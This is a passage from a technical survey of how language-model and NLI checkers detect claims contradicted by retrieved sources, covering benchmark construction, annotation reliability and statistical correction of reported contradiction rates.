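Both mistakes lower recall on the contradicted label equally. The table shows how four checkers labelled claims that really were contradicted. The first row comes from the SciHal test by Galimzianova and colleagues. The other three come from *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026), which gave small open models five retrieved sentences for each of 152 contradicted scientific claims. Some of the counts are calculated from the published recall.

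| Checker | Labelled contradicted | Labelled neutral | Labelled supported | Recall | Flagged by a two-label system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 113 | 7 | 17 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | About 121 | About 29 | 2 | 80% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 61 | 32 | 39% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 54 | 57 | 27% | 63% |

DeBERTa and Qwen3 have almost the same recall, but DeBERTa labeled 12% of the contradicted claims as supported, while Qwen3 did so for only 1%. The two models were tested on claims from different datasets, so this doesn't prove that Qwen3 is the safer checker. Llama 3.1 has only 39% recall, but a two-label system built on it would still flag 79% of the contradicted claims.

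Newer models also seem to make the less harmful mistake more often, reporting missing information rather than finding nothing wrong. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.7-Plus, on tax problems with contradictory inputs. When asked to verify the inputs, the models recognised 77% of the contradictions, reported missing information in 16% of cases and found nothing wrong in 7%. They did much worse when asked only to solve the problems, and the four most accurate models declined to answer only 0% to 15% of the contradictory ones. A model that can recognise a contradiction may therefore still overlook it unless the prompt asks for a check.

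### One changed detail

A false claim can share nearly all its words with the text that contradicts it. In an example from Yue and colleagues, New Bing's answer cited the job site Indeed for an average Amazon software engineer salary of $131,930 a year, but the cited page listed $132,147. GPT-4 labelled the claim supported, with the explanation that the two figures were very close.

Yue and colleagues attributed 30.6% of GPT-4's errors to missing fine details such as numbers and dates, 22.2% to misunderstanding the task or the labels, and 13.9% to failed symbolic comparisons, such as confusing "equal" with "approximately equal". In the remaining third, GPT-4 tended to overlook context and may have relied on its own knowledge. These percentages fit counts of 11, 8, 5 and 12 among the 36 errors it made on the New Bing claims.

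However, the percentages don't show what causes most missed contradictions, because the analysis covers every kind of error. Of its three published examples, only the salary claim, which illustrates symbolic comparison, is a missed contradiction. The example for fine detail is a neutral claim, about ketchup as a medicine, that GPT-4 labelled supported. The example for misunderstood labels is a supported claim that it labelled neutral.

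Current models catch most changed numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) took true claims from fact-checking sites, changed a number to make each one false, and asked models whether each claim was true or false. In one altered claim, US unemployment in February 2020 was "six percent", but the figure in the evidence was 3.5%. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 86% to 93% of claims with a plainly different value, depending on how the number was changed, and accepted the rest as true. These figures may overstate how well the model detects changed numbers, because it also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims.

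GPT-5.4 Pro had a lower average, 74%, over all six types of change. It caught only 39% of the claims in which a minus sign had been added to a number, and 17% of those in which "#" symbols had replaced the digits. The last result is weak evidence about contradictions, since a claim with a hidden number has no value for the source text to contradict.

Among the plain changes, GPT-5.4 Pro did worst when the new number also switched between digits and words. Letting a model reason before it answers can help with such cases. In *NumPert*, an earlier study of the same kind, Aarnes and Setty (2025) found that reasoning raised the detection rate for them from 59% to 78% for Qwen3-32B and from 56% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Reasoning did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate stayed at about 83% on these cases and fell from 97% to 90% on numbers replaced at random.

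A checker fine-tuned only on unaltered claims can miss most changed numbers. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B this way, it accepted 96% of the true claims but caught just 9% of the altered ones. The model had probably learned to recognise the style and topics of true claims instead of comparing their numbers with the evidence.

Similar wording also causes errors on claims that don't involve numbers. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On a collection of nine benchmarks, its most common error was accepting a claim because the wording resembled the source, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. On scientific claims, excessive caution accounted for 41% of errors, and confusion over negation or time for 33%.

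### Is a $217 gap a contradiction?

The two Amazon salaries differ by 0.16%, too little to matter to most people asking about pay. The page's figure is labeled an estimate based on the past 12 months and was last updated in April 2023, so New Bing may have repeated an earlier version of it. However, the claim is an exact figure attributed to Indeed, and an average can't have two values at once. De Marneffe and colleagues counted two statements as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. By that definition, the claim is contradicted if both figures cover the same period.

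The word "about" could change whether the salary claim counts as supported. Under the rules in *NumPert*, "about 1000 dollars" is still true if the evidence gives $1,025, but "about 1200 dollars" is not. By that standard, "about $132,000" would be supported and "$131,930" would not. This seems a sensible rule, but a benchmark that counts the salary claim as a full error gives it the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

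Models that reject more wrong approximations also tend to reject more valid ones. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95% of the wrong approximations in *NumPert* but accepted only 61% of the valid ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 81% of the valid ones but rejected only 68% of the wrong ones. Making a checker stricter about numbers may therefore help it miss fewer contradictions but cause it to flag more correct claims as contradicted.

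Another of Yue and colleagues' examples is even more doubtful as a contradiction. The claim put Norway's coastline at 100,915 km, including fjords and islands, while the source text gave a "low-resolution coastline" of over 25,000 km. The annotators labelled the claim contradicted, but the two figures may measure the coast at different levels of detail. ChatGPT labelled the claim supported, but on the false ground that the source text contained the figure of 100,915 km.

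### Exceptions far from the matching sentence

A source text may seem to support a claim in one sentence and rule it out in another. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved passage first describes aspirin as effective against fever and pain. It later mentions children, viral infections and Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver, and adds "avoid aspirin". The checker gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being supported, apparently because it gave too little weight to the warning.

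Adding information from a medical database lowered the score to 0.20 and changed the label to "not entailed". The user is no longer falsely reassured, but still isn't told that the passage warns against the treatment. The published passage is also heavily abridged, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Ji and colleagues provide some broader evidence from 47 claims about drug side effects where the database changed the verdict. They count 72% of these changes as corrections, mainly of harmful drug uses that the text-only checker had labelled supported.

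Splitting the source text into short pieces can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a museum's website says that visitors can return tickets for a full refund, but a note at the bottom excludes tickets for special exhibitions. A model then claims that all tickets are refundable. A checker that reads the two pieces separately may find that the first supports the claim and the second contradicts it. RefChecker labels a claim supported if any passage supports it, even when others contradict it, so it would miss the contradiction.

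### Conflicts that need some reasoning

Some contradictions contain no opposite words or mismatched numbers. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, one text says that police defused some rockets while about 100 people were working in a plant, and the other says that 100 people were injured. The numbers match, so a reader has to know that defused rockets do not explode to see the conflict.

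On the RTE3 test set, the 2008 detector recognised 8 of the 19 contradictions that involved opposite words, negation or numbers, but only 6 of the 53 that depended on sentence structure, subtler differences in wording or knowledge of the world. The first, simpler group made up 56% of the 131 natural contradictions the researchers collected, so a checker that handled only that group would miss almost half.

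Language models now know far more about the world, but checkers still struggle when evidence is scattered across a document. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, has two parts that often require reasoning over several passages, and the strongest checker's accuracy on them was only 44% and 54%. Giving checkers the full document did not raise accuracy on these parts, so poor retrieval can't be the main explanation. These scores cover all labels, so accuracy on contradicted claims alone may be higher or lower.

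Reasoning models also make mistakes before they compare a claim with its source. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on a sample of 40 claims. Without special instructions, the models split the claims into parts, and for about 30% of those parts they cited the wrong evidence or cited none when some existed. They also left out part of the claim 8% to 10% of the time. If the omitted part is the one that conflicts with the source, the model may label the whole claim supported. Neither model made a mistake when combining its verdicts on the parts into a final answer.

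Benchmarks may not reveal these weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch analysed about 24,100 explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote for benchmark examples, and found that most relied on locating a matching passage. Step-by-step verification was rare, at 0.9% even in RAGTruth, where it was most common. But the researchers kept only explanations that led to the correct label, which removed about a fifth of the examples, probably including many of the hardest. The benchmarks may therefore require more reasoning than the analysis suggests.

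### Contradictions that never reach the checker

If a RAG system doesn't retrieve the document that contradicts a claim, neutral is the correct label. A test of the checker will not count the missed contradiction as an error, although the user never learns about it.

When the source is a whole document and the checker sees only selected parts, failing to retrieve the contradicting evidence counts as a miss. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues measured this loss on 166 claims used to tune their search. For about 10 of them (6%), the five selected sentences included none of the evidence annotators had marked. At the same rate, about nine of the 152 contradicted claims in the main test would have lost their evidence, which could explain almost a third of Qwen3's neutral labels. In one part of *Peerify*, failed retrieval caused 54 of 150 errors. The missing passages supported the claims, but a search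 can miss contradicting passages in the same way.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how search systems deal with documents that make opposite claims. The researchers started with six datasets that list the facts a complete answer should cover and the documents that support each fact. A language model wrote the opposite of each fact and edited the supporting documents to match. In one edited document, a child's white blood cell count "often remains elevated" after an infection instead of returning to normal. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

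The researchers then added the edited documents and opposite facts to the datasets. The share of facts covered by the top 20 search results fell by about 15 percentage points for BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and by 18 points for two dense retrievers, which compare numerical representations of meaning. Some of this drop was probably unavoidable, because 20 documents now had to cover many more facts.

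A comparison within pairs avoids that problem. When the edit changed less than 2% of a document, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, while the dense retrievers did so in 56% and 58%, close to chance. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 is better at telling the versions apart. But consistently preferring the original doesn't help a system that needs to find the contradicting document. Some of the edits may also not have produced contradictions. Two annotators reviewed 120 pairs, and one judged 90% of the opposite facts to be genuine contradictions, the other 78%. The experiment did not include a checker, so it doesn't show how many contradictions a checker would miss because of retrieval.

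Extraction can also hide contradictions. If an answer recommends aspirin for fever in children and the extractor keeps only "Aspirin is recommended for fever", the checker can correctly label the claim supported without checking the dangerous part, that the recommendation is for children. To prevent this, Ji and colleagues instruct their extractor to keep negations and conditions, as in (Drug A, reduces X when, taken with food). Their extractor also merged several facts into one claim in 8 of the 50 sets of claims they inspected. A checker might then overlook one contradicted fact among several supported ones.

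The checker never labels facts that the extractor drops. RefChecker's extractor dropped one fact in nine. At that rate, if dropped facts are contradicted as often as the others, a checker that finds 90% of the contradictions among the extracted facts would find only about 80% of those in the original answer.

### Prompts that ask for an explicit conflict

Developers sometimes accept that a checker will miss more contradictions so that it reports fewer false ones. Ji and colleagues' prompt allows the contradicted label only if a passage "explicitly states the opposite of the claim". *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, uses a similar rule. It counts a claim that a company was founded in 1850 as refuted if the evidence gives 1920, but not if the evidence gives no founding date. According to the paper, a model without this rule treats missing evidence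 as conflicting evidence, and so labels too many claims false.

Such a rule should improve precision, because many claims wrongly labeled as contradicted are neutral. But it can also exclude contradictions that a reader has to infer. Nothing in the report about the defused rockets explicitly contradicts the claim that 100 people were injured, so a checker that follows the rule literally will label the claim neutral. A two-label system would still flag it, so this error is less dangerous than labeling the claim supported.

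Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with a different safeguard. They accepted Qwen3's "contradicted" label only if an NLI classifier agreed, and otherwise labelled the claim "neutral". Precision rose from 77% to 85%, while recall fell from 80% to 71%.

The NLI classifier alone had the opposite problem. It found 89% of the contradicted claims, but only 15% of the claims it labelled contradicted actually were. The formula that combined its results for the five sentences compared only the support and contradiction probabilities, so a tiny difference between them could decide the label even when the classifier gave neutral a probability close to 1. The classifier labelled 531 of the 1,025 neutral claims as contradicted.

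## Can the labels used to test checkers be trusted?

Test results can be misleading if the labels are wrong or the contradictions are unlike those in real answers. Researchers often create contradictions by altering true claims. This gives them plenty of examples, but a checker can score higher on them than it would on real output. Human annotators can label real claims instead, but when a label is rare, even a few mistakes distort the results for it. Language models cost less than human annotators, but two models can disagree about most of the claims in a dataset.

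### Altered legal claims

PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 legal claims, is a recent example of manufactured test data. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, modelled the claims on the short notes that American lawyers add in brackets after citing a case, for example to state what the court held. Lawyers nearly always cite a case because it supports their argument, so real notes would have contained very few contradictions.

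A language model wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, using real notes from legal briefs as examples. It then altered these claims to produce about 1,700 "refuted" claims and 850 "not found" ones, which correspond to the contradicted and neutral labels. The model had the full decision each time, so it could keep the altered claims on topic and close to the court's wording.

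| Label | What the alteration does | Average accuracy of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Replaces a statute, judge or other name with another from the same decision | 91% |
| Contradicted | Reverses the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
| Contradicted | Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Contradicted | Attributes the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
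| Neutral | Adds a relevant precedent that the decision never cites | 72% |
| Neutral | States that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses | 80% |
| Neutral | Adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | 81% |

Seven language models labelled the claims using the full decisions as source texts. Their F1 ranged from 0.93 to 0.98 on contradicted claims and from 0.61 to 0.97 on neutral ones. Overall, they labelled 15.4% of neutral claims as supported, but only 4.3% of contradicted ones. Neutral claims were therefore harder to detect than contradicted ones. On New Bing's answers, however, GPT-4 did well on neutral claims and poorly on contradicted ones.

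Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the generated labels, and some are open to dispute. In one decision, the court affirmed a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, and a claim described the case as one about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The benchmark labels this claim "not found" because the decision never uses those words, but at least six of the seven models gave a different answer. Demir and Canbaz conclude that the models relied on legal knowledge from their training. But they also accept that the description is legally accurate, and many lawyers would call the claim supported.

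The line between neutral and contradicted is also unclear for some of the alterations. If the claim is that the court distinguished a certain precedent, and the full decision never mentions that precedent, the decision arguably contradicts the claim. The models labelled 5.4% of neutral claims as contradicted, and some of those labels may be defensible.

### PARCEL with fewer contradictions

Half of PARCEL's claims are contradicted, far more than in real output. The pooled confusion matrix shows what share of supported, neutral and contradicted claims the seven models labelled contradicted. These shares can be used to estimate the models' results for a different mix of claims. The last column below uses an assumed mix of 85% supported, 12% neutral and 3% contradicted.

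| True label | Share labelled contradicted | Per 10,000 claims, PARCEL's mix | Per 10,000 claims, 85/12/3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2.0% | 50 | 170 |
| Neutral | 5.4% | 135 | 65 |
| Contradicted | 94.3% | 4,715 | 283 |
| *Precision* | | 96% | 55% |
| *F1* | | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Recall is 94.3% in both cases, but with the second mix, almost half of the claims labelled contradicted are not actually contradicted. Most of these errors now come from supported claims. The models rarely mislabel a supported claim as contradicted, but there are 28 times as many supported claims as contradicted ones.

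This calculation changes only the mix of labels. Natural contradictions may be harder to recognise than PARCEL's, for example if they depend on several distant passages. They may also be easier, because the model wrote PARCEL's claims to be deceptive and real mistakes can be obvious.

The models also differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. Judging by its published scores, Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, mislabelled at most 0.5% of supported claims and roughly 1% to 2% of neutral claims as contradicted. With the 85/12/3 mix, its precision would still be between 82% and 96%. However, Demir and Canbaz used this model to extract the real notes from the briefs, and it apparently wrote the claims too. If it misread a decision while writing a claim, it could repeat the mistake while checking, and the test would count its answer as correct.

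### Do altered claims resemble natural errors?

The types of contradiction in a test set depend on how researchers built it. De Marneffe and colleagues classified the 80 contradictions in the RTE3 development set and the 131 natural ones they had collected.

| Source of the conflict | RTE3 development set | Natural contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite words | 15% | 9% |
| Negation | 9% | 18% |
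| Numbers and dates | 9% | 29% |
| Words such as "managed to" or "may" | 5% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 16% | 3% |
| Subtler differences in wording | 19% | 21% |
| Knowledge of the world | 28% | 13% |

A checker that handles numbers well but sentence structure poorly would score worse on the constructed set than on the natural one. The natural set is also an imperfect guide to model output, because people wrote both texts in each pair and language models may make a different mix of mistakes.

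Tests with only one type of alteration can be even further from natural text. An earlier team had made contradictions by negating sentences that followed from a text, turning "a hunger strike was attempted" into "a hunger strike was not attempted". De Marneffe and colleagues built a similar set and ran their 2008 detector on it. The detector found 62.5% of these contradictions but only 19.4% of those in the RTE3 test set, a difference in recall that the rarity of contradictions cannot explain.

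In the negated set, the earlier team had also added negation to pairs that did not conflict, to stop programs from treating every "not" as a contradiction. On the similar set, the detector's false-alarm rate was about 37%, compared with 6% on RTE3. The manufactured test therefore made the detector look better at finding contradictions but worse at avoiding false alarms.

### Simulated and real test sets compared

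Besides their New Bing claims, Yue and colleagues built a simulated set from questions with known answers. They could make the claim that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side contradict its source by changing "Paul" to "Phillip" in the claim or to "John" in the source. To make a claim neutral, they replaced its source with a related document that did not contain the answer.

All ten fine-tuned models had a higher F1 on the simulated contradictions than on the real ones. Their training data included 20,000 examples made in much the same way, so they had probably learned to recognise this kind of substitution. The five models given only a prompt, with no examples, all did worse on the simulated contradictions than on the real ones. GPT-4's F1 was about half as high on the simulated ones.

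The simulated set was also a poor guide for choosing among fine-tuned models. T5, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had the three highest F1 scores on simulated contradictions and the three lowest on real ones. Some of this may be due to chance, because the New Bing set contains few contradictions, or to the difference in how common contradictions are in the two sets. Yue and colleagues warn that simulated errors may be too simple and too similar to one another.

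Yue and colleagues checked the simulated labels on 50 random examples and found that 84% were correct, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 92%. Some errors came from the original question-answering datasets, and others from the automatic rules for choosing a wrong answer or an unhelpful document. For instance, a substitute answer can be right if the question has more than one correct answer. These labeling errors may explain part of GPT-4's low score. GPT-4 may also have relied on what it learned in training when the source text had been edited to say something untrue.

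Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, found a larger drop from manufactured to real data. They built CAQA, a dataset of about 161,000 examples, from a database of facts. To create a contradiction, they replaced the answer in a set of facts with another of the same type, then had ChatGPT turn the altered facts into a passage. After fine-tuning on CAQA, Vicuna 13B, an open language model, reached an F1 of 0.94 on the dataset's contradicted claims. Its F1 on contradicted claims was 0.30 on 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE, an existing benchmark of answers with citations.

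The rarity of contradicted examples alone is unlikely to explain this drop. With the same error rates, the model's F1 would have fallen to 0.30 only if about 1% or fewer of the 215 ALCE examples (one or two) were contradicted. Further training on a small number of ALCE examples raised its F1 to 0.40, so the model had probably learned patterns that fit CAQA but not real answers.

### What manufactured data is good for

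Manufactured data provides enough contradictions to measure recall precisely. PARCEL has about 1,700, so the margin of error on a model's recall is about one percentage point. If 3% of natural claims are contradicted, researchers would have to label about 57,000 to find as many.

Researchers also know what they changed, so they can see which changes a checker misses. In PARCEL, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 95% of the claims with a changed condition but only 77% of those that confused the majority with a dissent. A developer could use that result to improve a legal checker. With natural errors, someone would first have to work out what was wrong with each claim.

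Careful construction can also produce dependable labels. Hu, Chen and colleagues labelled 300 CAQA examples by hand and scored a range of checkers against both the human labels and the automatic ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the checkers ranked almost the same with either set of labels. This is good evidence that the automatic labels are right, but it isn't evidence that the claims resemble real ones, because both sets of labels were for the same manufactured claims.

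Manufactured tests are therefore good for finding a checker's weaknesses, but much less reliable for predicting how often its "contradicted" labels will be correct in use.

### When human annotators disagree

A high overall rate of agreement between annotators can hide disagreement about a rare label. Hu and colleagues report 95% agreement for RefChecker's benchmark, but no separate figures for each label. They also had annotators remove triplets that didn't convey what the answer meant, so the remaining ones were probably easier to agree on.

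If the 95% agreement also applies to answers based on clean texts, where 6% of claims were contradicted, each annotator would label about 60 of every 1,000 claims contradicted, and the two would disagree on 50. If all 50 disagreements were about the contradicted label, both annotators would have chosen it for only 35 claims. When one annotator labelled a claim contradicted, the other would have agreed just 58% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, but the published 95% does not rule out this worst case.

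Measures that correct for chance agreement are more informative. The best known is kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. De Marneffe and colleagues compared their labels for the RTE3 test set with those of NIST, the US standards agency, and found a kappa of 0.81, which is good agreement for short, general texts. They note that another team had found low agreement on contradictions about protein interactions, and suggest that scientific material is harder to judge.

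Some disagreement comes from the definition of a contradiction. For example, Hu, Chen and colleagues count the claim that George Pal directed a production called Puppetoons as contradicted, because the cited page lists Arnold Leibovit as the director of *The Puppetoon Movie*, a 1987 film. These are different works, so both statements can be true, and neutral would be a better label.

The annotation guidelines that Yue and colleagues published mistakenly swap the definitions of "contradictory" and "extrapolatory", their term for neutral. The error probably did little harm, because the researchers labelled the data themselves and the worked example for "extrapolatory" uses the correct meaning. But anyone who reused the guidelines without noticing the error would swap the two labels.

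### Evidence of wrong labels

Annotators sometimes judge a claim with more information than the checker receives. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven datasets with human labels and examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5. They traced 26.8% of these errors to this mismatch. The annotators could usually read a whole web page, while the model saw only a passage from it. In 11.2% of the errors, the label itself seemed wrong for the passage.

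Li, Yue and colleagues caution that this does not mean a quarter of all labels are wrong. They looked only at cases where the model's answer differed from the label, and wrong labels are likely to be more common there. GPT-3.5's answers differed from the labels on about a quarter of the items in an average dataset, so if the 321 errors are typical, labels that seemed wrong make up roughly 3% of all items. The true figure would be higher if GPT-3.5's answers also matched some wrong labels.

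Reviewers can make mistakes too. In one published example of a doubtful label, the claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The passage states that by 2026, Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". That campaign was in 2002, so the original "supported" label seems correct, but Li, Yue and colleagues write that nobody could conclude from this passage that the claim is supported.

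Min and colleagues also found mistakes by the original annotators, as did the team that refined RAGTruth's labels. These reviews suggest that a few percent of labels in a typical dataset could be wrong. AttributionBench has only two labels, so it can't be used to tell whether "contradicted" is more or less reliable than "neutral".

### A few wrong labels can spoil a rare class

Suppose that 3% of claims are contradicted, and that annotators label all of these correctly but wrongly label 1% of the other claims contradicted. Out of 10,000 claims, they would record 300 real contradictions and 97 false ones. The labels would be 99% accurate overall, but about a quarter of the recorded contradictions (97 of 397) would be wrong.

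A perfect checker would find all 300 real contradictions, but the test would count the 97 claims wrongly labeled as contradicted as misses. The next table shows how the same 1% labeling error rate affects a perfect checker's score when the share of contradicted claims is different.

| Prevalence | Recorded contradictions that are wrong | Measured recall of a perfect checker | Measured F1 of a perfect checker |
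|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (as in SciHal) | 2% | 98% | 0.99 |
| 13% | 6% | 94% | 0.97 |
| 6% | 14% | 86% | 0.93 |
| 3% | 24% | 76% | 0.86 |
| 2% | 33% | 67% | 0.80 |

Overlooked contradictions affect measured precision instead. If the annotators in the 3% example also overlook 30 of the 300 real contradictions, a perfect checker will appear to raise 30 false alarms. Its measured precision drops to 90% and its F1 to 0.81. A checker that made the same mistakes as the annotators could score higher than one that was always right.

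Correcting the first kind of mistake takes fairly little work, because a second annotator has to review only the claims already labelled contradicted, fewer than 400 in this example. Finding the overlooked contradictions takes much more work because they are scattered among more than 9,600 other claims, although reviewers could start with the ones that several checkers flag.

Wrong labels may account for some of the low scores in tests on real output. For example, if GPT-4's test on New Bing contained only 12 claims labeled as contradicted, and two of those labels were wrong, even a perfect checker would have had a recall of only 83%.

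### Labels made by language models

Some researchers avoid the cost of human annotation by having a language model label the claims, so the labels depend on which model they choose. For *MedRAGChecker*, Ji and colleagues relied on GPT-4.1's labels, but they also had GPT-4o label the same pairs of claims and passages from four medical datasets.

| Dataset | Type of question | Same label from both models | Kappa |
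|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Research questions based on article titles | 96.2% | 0.84 |
| MedQuAD | Short consumer questions about diseases and drugs | 91.9% | 0.74 |
| LiveQA | Long consumer questions sent to a medical library | 68.9% | 0.53 |
| MedRedQA | Questions from a medical forum on Reddit | 32.1% | 0.13 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave different labels to about two thirds of the claims in MedRedQA, so a checker that matched GPT-4o's labels exactly would be marked wrong on those claims if it were tested against GPT-4.1's. The models differed most in how often they used the contradicted label. For answers from the three main medical models, GPT-4.1 labelled 48% to 51% of claims contradicted, while GPT-4o labelled 5% to 6% contradicted.

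The exact rates are uncertain because another table in the paper gives contradiction rates of 6% to 8% for the same systems with GPT-4.1. But the larger gap fits the low agreement between the models. Given the rates behind that gap and the paper's corresponding figures for supported claims, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could have agreed on at most about 39% of claims.

GPT-4o's lower rate of contradicted labels seems more plausible, because the prompt required an explicit conflict for that label. The passages also matched the questions poorly. Both models labeled only about 13% to 16% of the claims in the reference answers as supported. When passages rarely cover the subject of an answer, most of its claims should be neutral. GPT-4.1 may have treated missing evidence as a conflict, an error that other checkers also make. Only human labels for the same claims could confirm this.

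In Ji and colleagues' MedQuAD results, the ranking of medical systems by contradiction rate depends on which model labels the claims, although the researchers consider the rankings on MedQuAD and PubMedQA stable. Of the three main systems, Med-Qwen2-7B had the highest contradiction rate according to GPT-4.1 (9.4%) and the lowest according to GPT-4o (6.2%), even though the two models gave the same label to 92% of the claims. For MedRedQA, the researchers advise caution with the absolute figures.

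## What do these errors do to the scores of retrieval-augmented systems?

A RAG system's reported contradiction rate reflects both the system's errors and the checker's. Suppose a checker finds 80% of contradictions, wrongly labels 4% of other claims as contradicted, and reports a contradiction rate of 6%. The true rate is then about 2.6%. Out of every 1,000 claims, the checker flags about 21 real contradictions and 39 false ones, and misses about five.

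### Correcting the reported rate

For a prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the expected reported rate q is

q = pr + (1 − p)f

The right-hand side equals f + p(r − f), so the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or about 0.026. Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for any score that depends on a language model's verdicts. The formula assumes that the checker does better than random guessing, so that r is greater than f (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

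With this checker, a system that never contradicted its sources would still have a reported contradiction rate of 4%. Real improvements also look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate falls by only about a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.5%.

Lee and colleagues show that the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (1 − r + f), which is about 17% for this checker. Above that point, the reported rate is too low because missed contradictions outnumber false alarms. Most human-labelled rates for RAG systems are below 17%, so a checker like this one would usually make a system look worse than it is.

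### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

When contradictions are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. If f were 3% instead of 4%, the corrected rate in the example would be 3.9%, and if f were 5%, it would be 1.3%. Recall matters much less. The corrected rate would be 3.0% with a recall of 70% and 2.3% with a recall of 90%.

Developers have to estimate both error rates from claims with human labels. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

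[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of claims the checker labelled for the system, m₀ is the number of non-contradicted claims with human labels, and m₁ is the number of contradicted ones.

Suppose a checker flags 300 of a system's 5,000 claims, or 6%. On a separate set with human labels, it finds 80 of 100 contradictions and wrongly flags 20 of 500 other claims. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated contradiction rate of 2.6%, but the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to 4.9%. About 85% of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, so running the checker on more of the system's output would barely narrow the interval. Labeling 2,000 non-contradicted claims instead of 500 would shrink it to between 1.2% and 4.1%.

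A human-labelled set for this purpose should therefore contain mostly non-contradicted claims. In the example, the best mix is about 18 non-contradicted claims for every contradicted one. A simplified rule from Lee and colleagues gives only seven to one, because it uses the reported rate of 6% instead of the true rate.

Direct human labelling may be better than using the checker at all. If annotators labelled 600 random claims from the system and found 16 contradictions, the 95% interval for the contradiction rate would run from 1.6% to 4.3%, much narrower than the first interval above, which also took 600 human labels. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected model judge is most useful when the true rate is near 50%. By their formula, at a true rate of 2.6%, a checker with 80% recall would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.2% to beat direct human labelling.

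A third method combines the two. Prediction-powered inference starts with the contradiction rate that annotators find in a random sample of the system's claims. It then adjusts this rate according to how the checker's results on the sample differ from its results on all the claims:

estimate = h + λ(q − qₛ)

Here h is the human-labelled rate in the sample, qₛ is the checker's rate on the same sample, and q is its rate on all the claims. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the checker is useless, λ can be set to zero, which leaves h as the estimate. With 600 human labels and 5,000 checked claims, the interval in the example would be about an eighth narrower than with human labels alone.

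PPI++ needs a random sample from the system being scored. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that the basic version of prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of positives in the human-labelled set differs from the share in the data. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not have this problem, so it can use a labelled set with extra contradictions, provided that the checker's recall and false-alarm rate are the same on that set as on the data.

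*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on a much larger set. They calculated intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. Claims from the same answer are not independent either, so intervals for a retrieval-augmented system's score should be calculated by resampling whole answers.

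Three false alarms among 94 pairs is a rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. For a label as rare as "contradicted", a sample of that size would leave the corrected rate almost unknown. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates held when humans wrote both comments in a pair.

### How a ranking can reverse

A checker can rank two systems in the wrong order even if its error rates are the same for both. In the next example, it catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of neutral claims and 1% of supported ones. The last four columns show flags as a percentage of all claims.

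| System | Supported | Neutral | Contradicted | Flags on supported claims | Flags on neutral claims | Flags on contradicted claims | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 40% | 2% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| B | 91% | 5% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

System B contradicts its sources twice as often as system A but has a lower reported contradiction rate. Most of A's reported contradictions are neutral claims that the checker misclassified. With these error rates, replacing nine supported claims with neutral ones raises the reported rate about as much as replacing one with a contradicted claim.

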